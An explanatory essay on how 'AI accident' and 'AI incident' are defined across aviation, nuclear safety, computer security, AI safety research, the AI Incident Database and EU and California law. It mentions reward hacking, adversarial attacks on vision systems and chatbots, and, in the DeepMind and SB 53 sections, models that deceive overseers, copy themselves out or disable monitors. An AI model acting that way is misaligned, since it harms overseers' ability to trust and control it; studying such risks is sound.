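# "AI accident" and "AI incident": two ways of defining AI failure

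## The two words in aviation, nuclear safety and computer security

Some safety researchers use "AI accident" to mean harm from an AI system that its designers or operators did not intend. Maintainers of public databases, several legislatures and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, an intergovernmental body that drafts policy standards for mostly wealthy countries) prefer "AI incident". That usually means an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, whether or not anyone intended it. If a self-driving car misjudges a junction and hits a cyclist, the event is both an accident and an incident. A fraud in which someone uses a cloned voice to empty a person's bank account is an AI incident, but not an accident under the researchers' definition.

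Engineers, regulators and investigators had given "accident" and "incident" technical meanings before the words were applied to AI, but those meanings differ between fields. In some fields, an accident is more serious than an incident. In others, an accident is unintended, while an incident may be deliberate. Writers on AI have borrowed from both usages.

### Harm, hazard, near miss and misuse

Fields differ over what damage counts as harm. *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) collects existing definitions for the OECD. One safety standard for road vehicles covers only physical injury or damage to people's health. A more general guide adds damage to property and the environment. The EU's data protection law extends to discrimination, identity theft and loss of reputation. The broader definitions matter a good deal for AI, because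 an algorithm can discriminate against a group in a way that no one could detect from a single person's case.

A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. A near miss is an event that almost caused harm. Perset and colleagues illustrate the terms with a self-driving car. A model on sale with a known defect is a hazard. If one of those cars runs through a junction without stopping, and luck rather than a safety measure prevents a collision, that is a near miss. If the car causes harm, the event is an incident. The OECD's experts first treated near misses as a separate category but later put them under hazards, because they saw no objective way to decide when a hazard had come close enough to causing harm.

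Misuse is the use of an AI system outside its intended purpose. It need not be malicious. For example, someone who relies on a general chatbot for drug dosages may be misusing it in good faith. Intentional misuse is use meant to cause harm or break rules, such as making a deepfake (a realistic but fabricated image or video) to humiliate someone. Intent can be hard to judge, though. Perset and colleagues mention an employer who uses facial recognition to monitor staff without their knowledge. The employer intends the monitoring but may not consider it harmful.

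### Accidents as the graver events

Of the three fields, aviation most clearly separates the two words by severity. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 830.2 Definitions* defines an aircraft accident as an occurrence in the operation of an aircraft in which anyone dies or suffers serious injury, or in which the aircraft sustains substantial damage. An incident is an occurrence "other than an accident" that affects or could affect safe operation. Serious injury includes a broken arm but not a broken finger, and substantial damage does not include a dent in the aircraft's skin or the failure of a single engine.

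The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) has nearly the same definition, but it also counts a missing aircraft as an accident, even before anyone knows what happened to it. The regulation also has a middle term, "serious incident", for an event whose circumstances show a high probability of an accident. This is close to what other fields call a near miss. In the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a serious incident is one that leads to grave harm.

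The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, explains the aviation distinction in *Defining an “AI Incident”* with the example of a small cockpit fire. The fire is an incident if the crew put it out quickly, but an accident if it burns them while they are putting it out. (Under US law, the burns would have to be second or third degree, or cover more than 5 per cent of the body, for the fire to count as an accident.) Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and the database partly credits the industry's practice of recording and examining what goes wrong. IO-Aero's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* reproduces the coding scheme for those records, in which accidents and incidents generally "differ only in the degree of injury" or of damage to the aircraft.

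The nuclear field separates incidents from accidents by severity. States use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how serious an event is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes each of the scale's seven levels as about ten times as severe as the one below. Events at levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and those at levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with consequences such as deaths, a large release of radioactivity or a melted reactor core.

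The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, also keeps "accident" for the worse outcome but treats accidents as a kind of incident. Its online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines an incident as a "past hazardous event" (*incident*, 2013) and a hazardous event as one that can cause harm (*hazardous event*, 2013). An incident that caused harm may be called an accident, and one that did not may be called a near miss. ISO 45001, the international standard for workplace safety, relates the terms in the same way, and the European Union Agency for Railways' *Incident* reproduces its scheme.

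The IEC counts every accident as an incident, but aviation treats the two as separate categories. A count of aviation incidents therefore leaves out crashes, while a count using the IEC's definition would include them. The usual definition of an AI incident matches the IEC's on this point because it includes events that did real damage, even though the AI Incident Database takes aviation as its model.

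### Accidents as the events nobody intended

In everyday English an accident is something that nobody did on purpose. Breaking a plate is an accident if you drop it but not if you throw it. (An unintended event can still be someone's fault, which is why some road-safety campaigners object to calling car crashes accidents.) Technical vocabularies also use this sense. Another IEC entry, Electropedia's *accident* (2017), defines an accident as an "unintended event or series of events" that results in death, injury, environmental damage or the loss of a system or service. The IEC has therefore published both meanings in the same dictionary.

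The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) defines an accident as any unintended event, such as an operating error or an equipment failure, whose actual or potential consequences for safety are not negligible. An incident can be any of these or an unauthorised act, "malicious or non-malicious". The glossary comments that a split by severity alone has "little basis in general usage", since an incident can be major too, and that "unlike an accident, an incident can be caused intentionally". It also notes a "fundamental mismatch" with the 2008 manual for INES, because an event that is an accident under the safety standards may be only an incident on the scale. The glossary says this is not a serious problem from day to day, because the two vocabularies serve separate purposes, but that it could confuse journalists and the public. An IAEA leaflet on INES tells users not to rate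 security-related events or malicious exposure to radiation on the scale.

Computer security specialists, who have to assume that someone may be attacking, say "incident". Perset and colleagues explain that "accident" could mislead people about the nature of harm that an adversary may have caused. The security sense of "incident" depends little on motive in the standards they quote. In the ISO/IEC standard, an information security incident is one or more events that can harm an organisation's assets or compromise its operations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition requires an actual impact that calls for response and recovery. For industrial control systems, an incident is an event that violates the system's security policy. A ransomware attack would meet all of these definitions, and an employee's careless deletion of a customer database could too. The term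 therefore suits people who must respond before they know whether the harm was intentional.

These usages come from different professions. In the nuclear industry, safety staff protect people from radiation during normal operation and when something goes wrong, while security staff guard against theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. Until recently the two groups wrote their guidance separately, and the IAEA found that they had come to use even "detection" differently. Safety staff use it to mean sensing radiation with an instrument, and security staff use it to mean discovering that a security event is under way, perhaps from a tip-off. AI systems need both kinds of attention, because they malfunction without being attacked and people also steal their data or poison their training material.

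### The Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015, an Airbus A320 of the German airline Germanwings crashed in the French Alps on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, killing all 150 people on board. France's civil aviation investigators, the BEA, published their findings in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016). The co-pilot had waited until he was alone in the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. The investigators attributed the crash to his "deliberate and planned action", and the report's summary is headed "Deliberate flight into terrain". The report's title still uses the word "Accident", which people would not ordinarily use for a deliberate crash.

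The label follows from a legal definition based on outcome. The EU definition takes some account of intent, because it excludes injuries that people inflict on themselves or on each other. A stabbing in the cabin would therefore not be an aviation accident, and on a strict reading the exception might cover even the deaths of the Germanwings passengers. But the EU definition also covers damage to the aircraft, with no exception for deliberate damage, and that seems enough to make the crash an accident. The US definition has no exception for injuries that people inflict on themselves or on each other.

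Investigators record intent separately. Under the occurrence categories of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, coders enter suicides as "Security Related" events and keep intentional crashes out of the category for controlled flight into terrain. An investigation can therefore start before anyone knows whether a crash was intentional. The BEA opened its investigation on the day of the crash, and its staff suspected unlawful interference only after reading out the cockpit voice recorder. EU law requires investigators to tell the competent authorities at that point but allows the safety investigation to continue, as the BEA's did. If the BEA's mandate had covered only unintentional crashes, it would have lost the case just as it began to understand what had happened.

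The investigators then asked a question that would have suited many other crashes: why was the co-pilot still flying two weeks after a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis? Medical certification relied on pilots to report their own illnesses. The co-pilot probably feared for his licence, and he had no insurance against the loss of income. German rules gave doctors no clear guidance on when public safety outweighs a patient's confidentiality. The BEA made eleven recommendations about such matters and, as the law requires, apportioned no blame. This supports using a broad category, because a deliberate act can expose the same sort of weakness in a system as a mistake does.

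Using one word for problems caused by malice and by a pilot's incapacity, however, may make it harder to see when a defence against one weakens the defence against the other. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required reinforced cockpit doors because they assumed any threat would come from outside the cockpit. In 2015 such a door kept out the people who might have saved the aircraft. The BEA considered alternative designs but recommended none, because it judged an attack by outsiders to be the greater danger.

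Workplace reporting has a similar but smaller oddity, in that a beating at work could count as an accident. EFRAG's *Work-related incident* (2023), an entry in the glossary for European companies' sustainability reports, lists violence and harassment among the possible causes of an incident. It adds that an incident with injuries is often called an "accident".

The table applies each vocabulary to the same kinds of event. It follows the wording of the definitions, and everyday practice is probably looser.

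| Vocabulary | Unintended, grave harm | Deliberate, grave harm | Unintended, no harm but real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and EU aviation law | Accident | Accident, if the aircraft is badly damaged | Incident |
| INES nuclear scale | Accident | Outside the scale | Incident |
| IEC entry for "incident" | Accident, and so also an incident | Accident, and so also an incident | Near miss, and so also an incident |
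| IAEA glossary | Accident, and also an incident | Incident only | Accident, and also an incident |
| Computer security | Incident | Incident | Incident under some standards |

Researchers who speak of AI accidents use "accident" to mean that the harm was unintended. Their definition has no severity threshold, so it includes trivial harms that nobody wanted but excludes a deliberate mass poisoning carried out with an AI system's help. To a pilot, "incident" suggests that something worse was narrowly avoided, but in most writing on AI it does not.

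## "AI accident": harm that designers did not intend

Discussions of AI accidents often cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda by machine-learning researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper words its definition in three ways. The abstract and conclusion define accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of AI systems. The introduction more specifically attributes this behavior to people specifying the wrong objective, being careless about the learning process or making other errors in implementing machine learning. A later passage describes an accident as a situation in which a designer had some purpose in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results".

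The first two wordings imply that someone did a poor job. The third requires that the harm be unexpected, which can happen even to a careful team. Suppose a company's own tests show that its recommendation algorithm steers some teenagers towards material about self-harm, and the company releases it anyway because it keeps people watching. Nobody wanted the harm, so it is arguably an accident under the first two wordings, but the third excludes it because the harm was expected. Much of the later criticism concerns harms of this sort.

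### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design process went wrong and illustrate each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may have chosen the wrong objective (the formal rule that scores the system's behaviour). A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the vase does not affect its score. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision or cover the mess up, which the paper calls reward hacking.

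The problem of scalable oversight arises when the designer can recognise the right behaviour but checking it often is impractical. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but people would not want it to ask about every object it finds.

Even with the right objective, learning can go wrong. While experimenting with ways to mop, the robot might put a wet mop into an electrical socket (a failure of safe exploration). If it was trained on factory floors, it might use chemicals too harsh for an office. This is an example of distributional shift, in which a system encounters conditions unlike those of its training.

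The remedies are technical too. To protect the vase, a designer could penalise the robot according to how much the room differs from its starting state. But the robot would then resist every change, including those that people make. It would be better to measure how much the room differs from how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive. The designer then has to define "passive", which is difficult if the robot is carrying a heavy box when it stops.

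Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy but treated accidents as another class of problem. In their list of related topics, "security" concerns what an adversary can do to a machine-learning system, and "abuse" concerns people who use one to attack others. They acknowledged that the topics overlap. Amodei gave an example two months later in Conn's *Transcript* (2016), a conversation published by the Future of Life Institute. Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas, which he attributed partly to training data largely of white people. The error was both a case of distributional shift and a failure of fairness.

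At the time, public discussion of AI accidents was mostly about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and his co-authors thought such scenarios led to needless speculation. Amodei did not dismiss the scenarios, and said in the interview that they describe what side effects or reward hacking would look like in a system more capable than people. He disagreed about tactics, because researchers can test a present-day system, find out which part of a predicted problem is real and try again. He reported that Oren Etzioni, an outspoken sceptic about long-term AI risk, was also pleased with the paper. Because the paper treated accidents as an engineering problem, people could agree on the work without first agreeing about superintelligence.

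### Whose intention counts

Five years later, Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, addressed policymakers. Their brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, contrasts accidents with intentional misuse. A government that uses algorithms to discriminate by race is misusing AI, while software that discriminates without anyone wanting it to has caused an accident. (For accidents that had already happened, they cite the AI Incident Database, and they thank its developer, Sean McGregor, for feedback.)

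Arnold and Toner describe three types of failure, a scheme they take from DeepMind's safety team, and illustrate them with invented scenarios, most of which have some basis in real events:

- **Robustness:** abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. Driverless taxis that brake for human faces start braking for Bruce Springsteen's face on the sides of buses, and thousands of collisions follow.
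- **Specification:** the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. Software with instructions to minimise unplanned outages on a chip factory's packaging line destroys the machines that make the chips, which leaves nothing to package.
- **Assurance:** people cannot adequately monitor or control the system. Ambulance dispatchers see their software sending calls from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens, and do nothing because its odd decisions have always turned out well before.

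One of the robustness scenarios is harder to reconcile with the contrast between accidents and misuse. In it, the US Air Force uses a system called Elendil to pick out enemy vehicles in drone footage. Insurgents steal its code and work out which painted patterns will fool it. They paint "non-enemy" patterns on their own vehicles and "enemy" patterns on parked school buses. Elendil flags the buses, analysts order strikes, and 140 schoolchildren die while the insurgents' leader escapes.

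Arnold and Toner present this as an AI accident even though the insurgents planned it. The label makes sense only if the relevant intentions are those of the people who built and ran Elendil. The Air Force did not want to kill children. The insurgents' intentions do not count because the insurgents did not design or operate the system. They only changed what its cameras recorded.

The phrase "designers or operators" has to mean that neither party intended the harm. The developer of a voice-cloning tool does not intend fraud, so if one party's innocence were enough, nearly every fraud committed with the tool would be an accident. The definition also leaves out harm that both parties intended. If Elendil had correctly identified the leader's convoy and the strike had killed him, that would not have been an accident, and the Air Force would hardly have called it misuse.

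Other writers would probably classify the attack on the buses differently. Amodei and colleagues would presumably have put it under security. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, covers adversarial attacks in a separate section, with examples such as stickers that make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attack on the school buses involves both safety and security as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reporting, defines them: safety means protecting outsiders from the AI system, and security means protecting the system from malicious outsiders.

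Arnold and Toner's choice still has a practical justification. The Springsteen advert and the painted buses can both fool a vision system because it can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, so engineers who fix that weakness help protect against both. But an engineer who thinks only of accidents may test for unlucky inputs and neglect the worst ones an enemy could devise.

### Structure as a third category

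The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already found the division into accidents and misuse too narrow. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they called it a prevailing approach but objected that both categories direct attention to "the last step in a causal chain". People who think in terms of misuse try to stop or deter the malicious user, and people who think in terms of accidents try to make the engineer more careful. They argued that in many situations, changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

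Their main example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing that ability and strike first in a crisis. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or anyone misusing one. Such risks are structural, meaning that they arise from competition, incentives or institutions.

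Zwetsloot and Dafoe also used structure to explain accidents. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that function off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Structural risk is an alternative to accident and misuse in the nuclear example, but here it contributed to an accident, so the three categories overlap.

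### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

The AI researcher David Krueger objected more strongly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), arguing that most existential risk from AI ("x-risk") is structural, like climate change. To him, "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, which absolves developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain. He expected the people responsible to fall somewhere in between, not wanting a catastrophe but accepting some chance of one for a large personal benefit. He added in a comment, "A known side-effect is not an accident", which amounts to insisting on the word "unexpected" in the third of the 2016 wordings.

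Several readers replied that calling something an accident does not excuse anyone. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was the more forgiving word, since it implies that no particular person or organisation was at fault, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Krueger called this a good point. He worried that people would think developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

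Byrnes and Shah seem to be right about what "accident" means, at least as engineers use the word. But Krueger said his main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities, and Byrnes agreed with him on that. Byrnes imagined a war in which each side has a powerful AI system and humanity dies in the crossfire. He would call this neither an accident nor misuse, because the generals on each side wanted their system to win. He still wanted a word for cases in which an AI kills people and those who switched it on did not want that, because in his experience newcomers assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about someone causing it on purpose. That is a fair reason to keep the word "accident" without claiming that accident and misuse cover every case.

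### Failures outside the design

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the 2016 categories on real failures. (The workshop paper appeared online in 2024, but its latest references date from 2020, so it probably predates Arnold and Toner's brief.) The Uber crash looks like a failure of safe exploration, because the company was gathering experience on public roads, but the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Managers could review recordings of their test drivers but rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car did not distinguish a white truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too much.

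Raji and Dobbe draw a similar lesson from a medical case. A cancer centre in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a tool based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so the tool drew on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help doctors. In the 2016 paper's terms, this is a problem of scalable oversight, because the designers had to use a substitute for what they wanted the system to learn. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some medical tasks are poorly suited to machine learning in the first place. They conclude that researchers should consider everyone whom a system affects, and "not just alignment with technical design intent".

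Arnold and Toner's brief supplies a good reply to part of this. They list five factors that make severe accidents likelier:

- competitive pressure, which tempts organisations to cut corners on testing and operator training
- complex systems, in which one component's error spreads in ways that are hard to trace
- systems that act too fast for people to intervene
- untrained or distracted users
- many copies of one model, so that a single flaw can cause harm in many places at once

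Competitive pressure fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of Uber, and inattentive users were involved in both car crashes. Defining an accident by what the designers intended therefore determines which events to investigate, but it doesn't prevent investigators from tracing the causes back to management, markets and training.

The reply does not answer Raji and Dobbe's other complaint, that the designers' aims may be bad for other people. Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over the exposure of private information. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have compromised without a legal threat. They also mention poorly paid workers who label disturbing images, and developers who collect millions of faces to train facial recognition. In these cases, harm can occur even when the system works as planned. Such harms are not accidents,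 so a field that equates safety with preventing accidents will tend to leave them to others. Dobbe returned to the theme in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

### Misalignment and mistakes

Google DeepMind has since divided up what "accident" used to cover. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Rohin Shah, who replied to Krueger, is the lead author, and Dafoe is a co-author. The paper names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

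Misalignment and mistakes both involve harm that the developer did not intend, but they differ in whether the system "knows" it is causing that harm. For example, an AI is misaligned if it gives its overseers convincing answers that it knows are false. An AI running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line without knowing that the line needed maintenance.

"Know" is used unusually broadly here: a system knows the reason for a harm if that reason lies in the model or its training, where someone could in principle find it. The system need not be aware of the reason or able to explain it. A model that marks down loan applicants from a minority group therefore counts as misaligned. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral, the reason for the harm lies outside the system, and the joke counts as a mistake.

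Under this scheme, the cleaning robot that hides a mess to earn its reward is misaligned. The robot with the wet mop seems to have made a mistake, because it knew nothing about electricity. But the boundary between mistakes and misalignment is not sharp, because one could also blame the robot's training data, and Shah and colleagues treat faulty training data as a source of misalignment.

They draw this distinction because the remedies differ. When there is no adversary, they expect ordinary safety engineering to work, such as testing thoroughly, checking each action before the system carries it out and deploying in stages. They consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper. Against misalignment they propose precautions from computer security, such as treating the model as an untrusted insider.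 Structural risks are those that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would have prevented, which is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. The paper leaves these aside too, because a developer acting alone can do little about them.

Shah and colleagues stress that the scheme is "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and do not cover everything. Two areas would overlap, for example, if a misaligned system recruited a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. This caveat avoids the mistake Krueger complained about.

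The company's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), lists the four areas as "misuse, misalignment, accidents, and structural risks", replacing the paper's "mistakes" with "accidents". This use of "accident" is much narrower than the one from 2016, when a system that gamed its reward was a standard example. Here, that system would come under misalignment. The possibility that most worries Shah and colleagues is an AI that deliberately deceives and disempowers people in pursuit of its own goal, which would also be an accident under the 2016 definition. A reader who applies the older meaning to DeepMind's post could conclude that the company has set aside the risk it takes most seriously.

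Other recent usage is mixed. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, revised May 2025) keeps the older terms in its title. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses "misalignment" where earlier writers would probably have used "accident". In 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, *Whose Risks Count?* and *Beyond Predictable Paths* all use "incident". That word is expected in their subjects, which are governance, corporate disclosure and security reporting, so they are weak evidence that safety researchers have given up "accident". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) is more suggestive. It traces the failures of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, to features of the system, its context and its errors in reasoning. Amodei and colleagues had also asked why systems fail, but they called the failures accidents, while the 2025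 paper uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident.

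## "AI incident": harm involving AI, whatever the intent

When the AI Incident Database opened in November 2020, its founder, McGregor, used "incident" for something close to what safety researchers call an accident. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) applied the word to "intelligent system failures experienced in the real world", whether of safety or fairness. McGregor argued that companies kept repeating the same mistakes because the field had no shared record of them.

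The database was meant to help people who were about to release a product. One of McGregor's examples is a risk officer at a social network that plans to add automatic translation. A search for "translate" would turn up an incident in which a user was arrested because a post saying "good morning" was translated as "attack them". The risk officer could not rule out such errors but could make sure that the site labelled its machine translations.

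The Partnership on AI, which first ran the database, had both companies and non-profit groups on its board. One of its working groups considered endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition but could not agree on whether anyone should improve computer vision for use on people at all. McGregor therefore designed the database to collect reports without judging them, and let outside groups add their own classifications. The third entry, on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, had 18 reports, which differ on how much the technology was to blame.

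By 2022 the editors had a backlog of reports about AI systems that, as far as they knew, had not yet harmed anyone. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed filing these separately. An incident would be an "alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated", and an issue would be an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". Computer security similarly distinguishes a weakness in software from an event in which that weakness exposes someone's data. In a blog post about the change, McGregor and colleagues gave the example of a news story about altered street signs that could fool image recognition, which was an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

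Some cases were harder to classify. The database had received at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but the editors knew of no Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. They could have counted the system's existence as a harm to Palestinians' privacy. But the people running the checkpoints might have imposed much the same harm without it. A second category let the editors keep such reports without deciding whether the AI system had caused harm.

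### The database's current rules

The editors now follow the second version of their rules, which Atherton and McGregor issued in October in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). The rules still define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, but now specify harm "to people, property, or the environment". The word "alleged" matters because the editors record what public sources claim and do not investigate every claim themselves.

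Editors decide whether an AI system is implicated by applying a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If so, they exclude the event. For example, if a company's AI programme leaks employee data because of ordinary faults in its access controls, the leak is not an AI incident, even though the company was collecting the data for AI. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter could probably have managed without it, but one who uses AI to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone probably could not. An event can pass the test even if the AI system was not the only cause and its developer did nothing wrong.

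An event counts as a near harm if something outside the system prevented the damage. Examples include a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, or a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to someone using a cloned voice. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked. This rule keeps routine successes out of the database, but it also leaves little evidence there of how often a safeguard was the only thing preventing an injury.

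The harm need not be severe. A court filing that someone had to correct or an unjustified account suspension may qualify. A chatbot being offline for an afternoon does not qualify, and a false answer that nobody relied on is at most an issue.

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to include harm whether it is accidental, negligent, malicious or "institutionally produced". The last category would presumably cover the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many of the children went into foster care. Editors can record such a case without deciding whether the algorithm malfunctioned or did what officials wanted. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the scandal as a hard case for other reasons.

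Intent still has a place in the guide. Section 2.5 describes three "lenses" that editors may find useful:

- Misuse: someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm, as in a deepfake scam, even if the tool worked as designed.
- Failure: a system does something harmful that is contrary to its task or to reasonable expectations, as when a legal drafting tool invents a precedent and the invention ends up in court.
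- Security: an attacker exploits a weakness in an AI system, for example by manipulating a support chatbot into handing over someone's account.

These lenses can overlap. The chatbot's attacker misused it, and the chatbot also failed at its job. Of the three lenses, "failure" is closest to what the researchers call an "accident", so the database still distinguishes accidents from misuse, but an incident's inclusion does not depend on that distinction.

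### The people who worked on both terms

Paeth and colleagues mention "AI accidents" as an alternative term, "less popular and nominally excludes purposeful harms". They cite a brief by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, who had both helped to build the AI Incident Database. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge Arnold's contribution to the database's first incident criteria and definition. Toner sat on its board, and the database now lists her as an emeritus member. It also credits both of them with collecting many incidents.

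The OECD drew on the same group of people. Kevin Paeth did initial research and drafting for its definition, and Sean McGregor commented on it, as did Heather Frase of the think tank where Arnold and Toner worked. The two terms therefore don't belong to separate camps. Arnold and Toner seem to have chosen "accident" to warn policymakers about one class of harm, while the database's term had to cover everything that people might submit.

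### The OECD's definition

The OECD took up an objection from computer security that "accident" can mislead people when harm is malicious, since people can attack AI systems or use them for plainly illegal purposes. Perset and colleagues thought the word might still be preferable where the aim is to reduce a risk of catastrophic failure that is nearly always present in normal operation, as in aviation or nuclear power. Researchers who fear catastrophic misalignment could defend using the word for this reason.

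Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, then set out the definition that the OECD uses. It has four parts:

- There must be an "event, circumstance or series of events". The wording allows for small incidents that together amount to a serious one.
- The cause must be the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems". Development can cause harm before release, for example if a company infringes copyright by training a model on other people's work. A note explains that "use" includes use outside the intended purpose and "intentional or unintentional misuse".
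- The cause must "directly or indirectly" lead to harm. If it only "could plausibly lead" to harm, the event is an AI hazard, and so is a near miss.
- The harm must be of a listed kind: injury or damage to health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, and disinformation comes under rights.

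The definition does not mention intent. If it covered only "malfunction", it would be close to the researchers' idea of an accident, but it also covers "use", which includes fraud and harassment. The word "accident" appears only in an annex, as a possible level of severity between "serious incident" and "catastrophe".

The OECD and the AI Incident Database both count harm from malicious uses of AI as an incident, but only the database also counts near misses. If a bank employee stops a voice-cloning fraud in time, the attempt is an incident under the database's definition and a hazard under the OECD's. The OECD's public monitor still collects hazards, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that users can choose to see incidents, hazards or both. The difference therefore matters little to someone browsing the monitor, but it matters much more when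 a definition determines what a company must report.

### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, both use narrower terms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a July 2026 survey by Harleen Kaur Sidhu and colleagues, compares the two laws and finds that neither defines the standalone term "incident".

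In the AI Act, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company providing the system has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report the rest.

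The harm must have happened. The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, was broader. Perset and colleagues quote it as covering an incident that "leads, might have led or might lead" to such harm. The final text dropped the last two possibilities, so it excludes most near misses.

The definition is less clear about intent, since it mentions neither intent nor the Act's terms for misuse. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, and Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, a law firm's summary, gives misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples. These are all malfunctions, so they do not settle whether a company must report a crime that someone committed with a working system. It probably must if the harm is grave enough, because "incident" would add nothing to the definition if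 it meant only a malfunction. The Commission also wants to align with the OECD's framework where it can, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, and the OECD counts intentional misuse.

The timetable is also uncertain. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and lawyers expected that duty to begin in August 2026. The EU has since moved its main deadline for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, but the delay may not cover reporting. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have issued it by early December.

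Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The draft guidance does not cover this duty, although it is the one that applies to companies such as OpenAI.

California's "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
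2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it.

Developers must report such an event to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

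None of these clauses requires a person to intend harm. The first implies only that somebody acted without permission. The third is close to the researchers' idea of an accident. The fourth concerns misalignment and is the only one that doesn't require harm, so a developer that catches its model disabling a monitor may have to report it even if nothing else went wrong.

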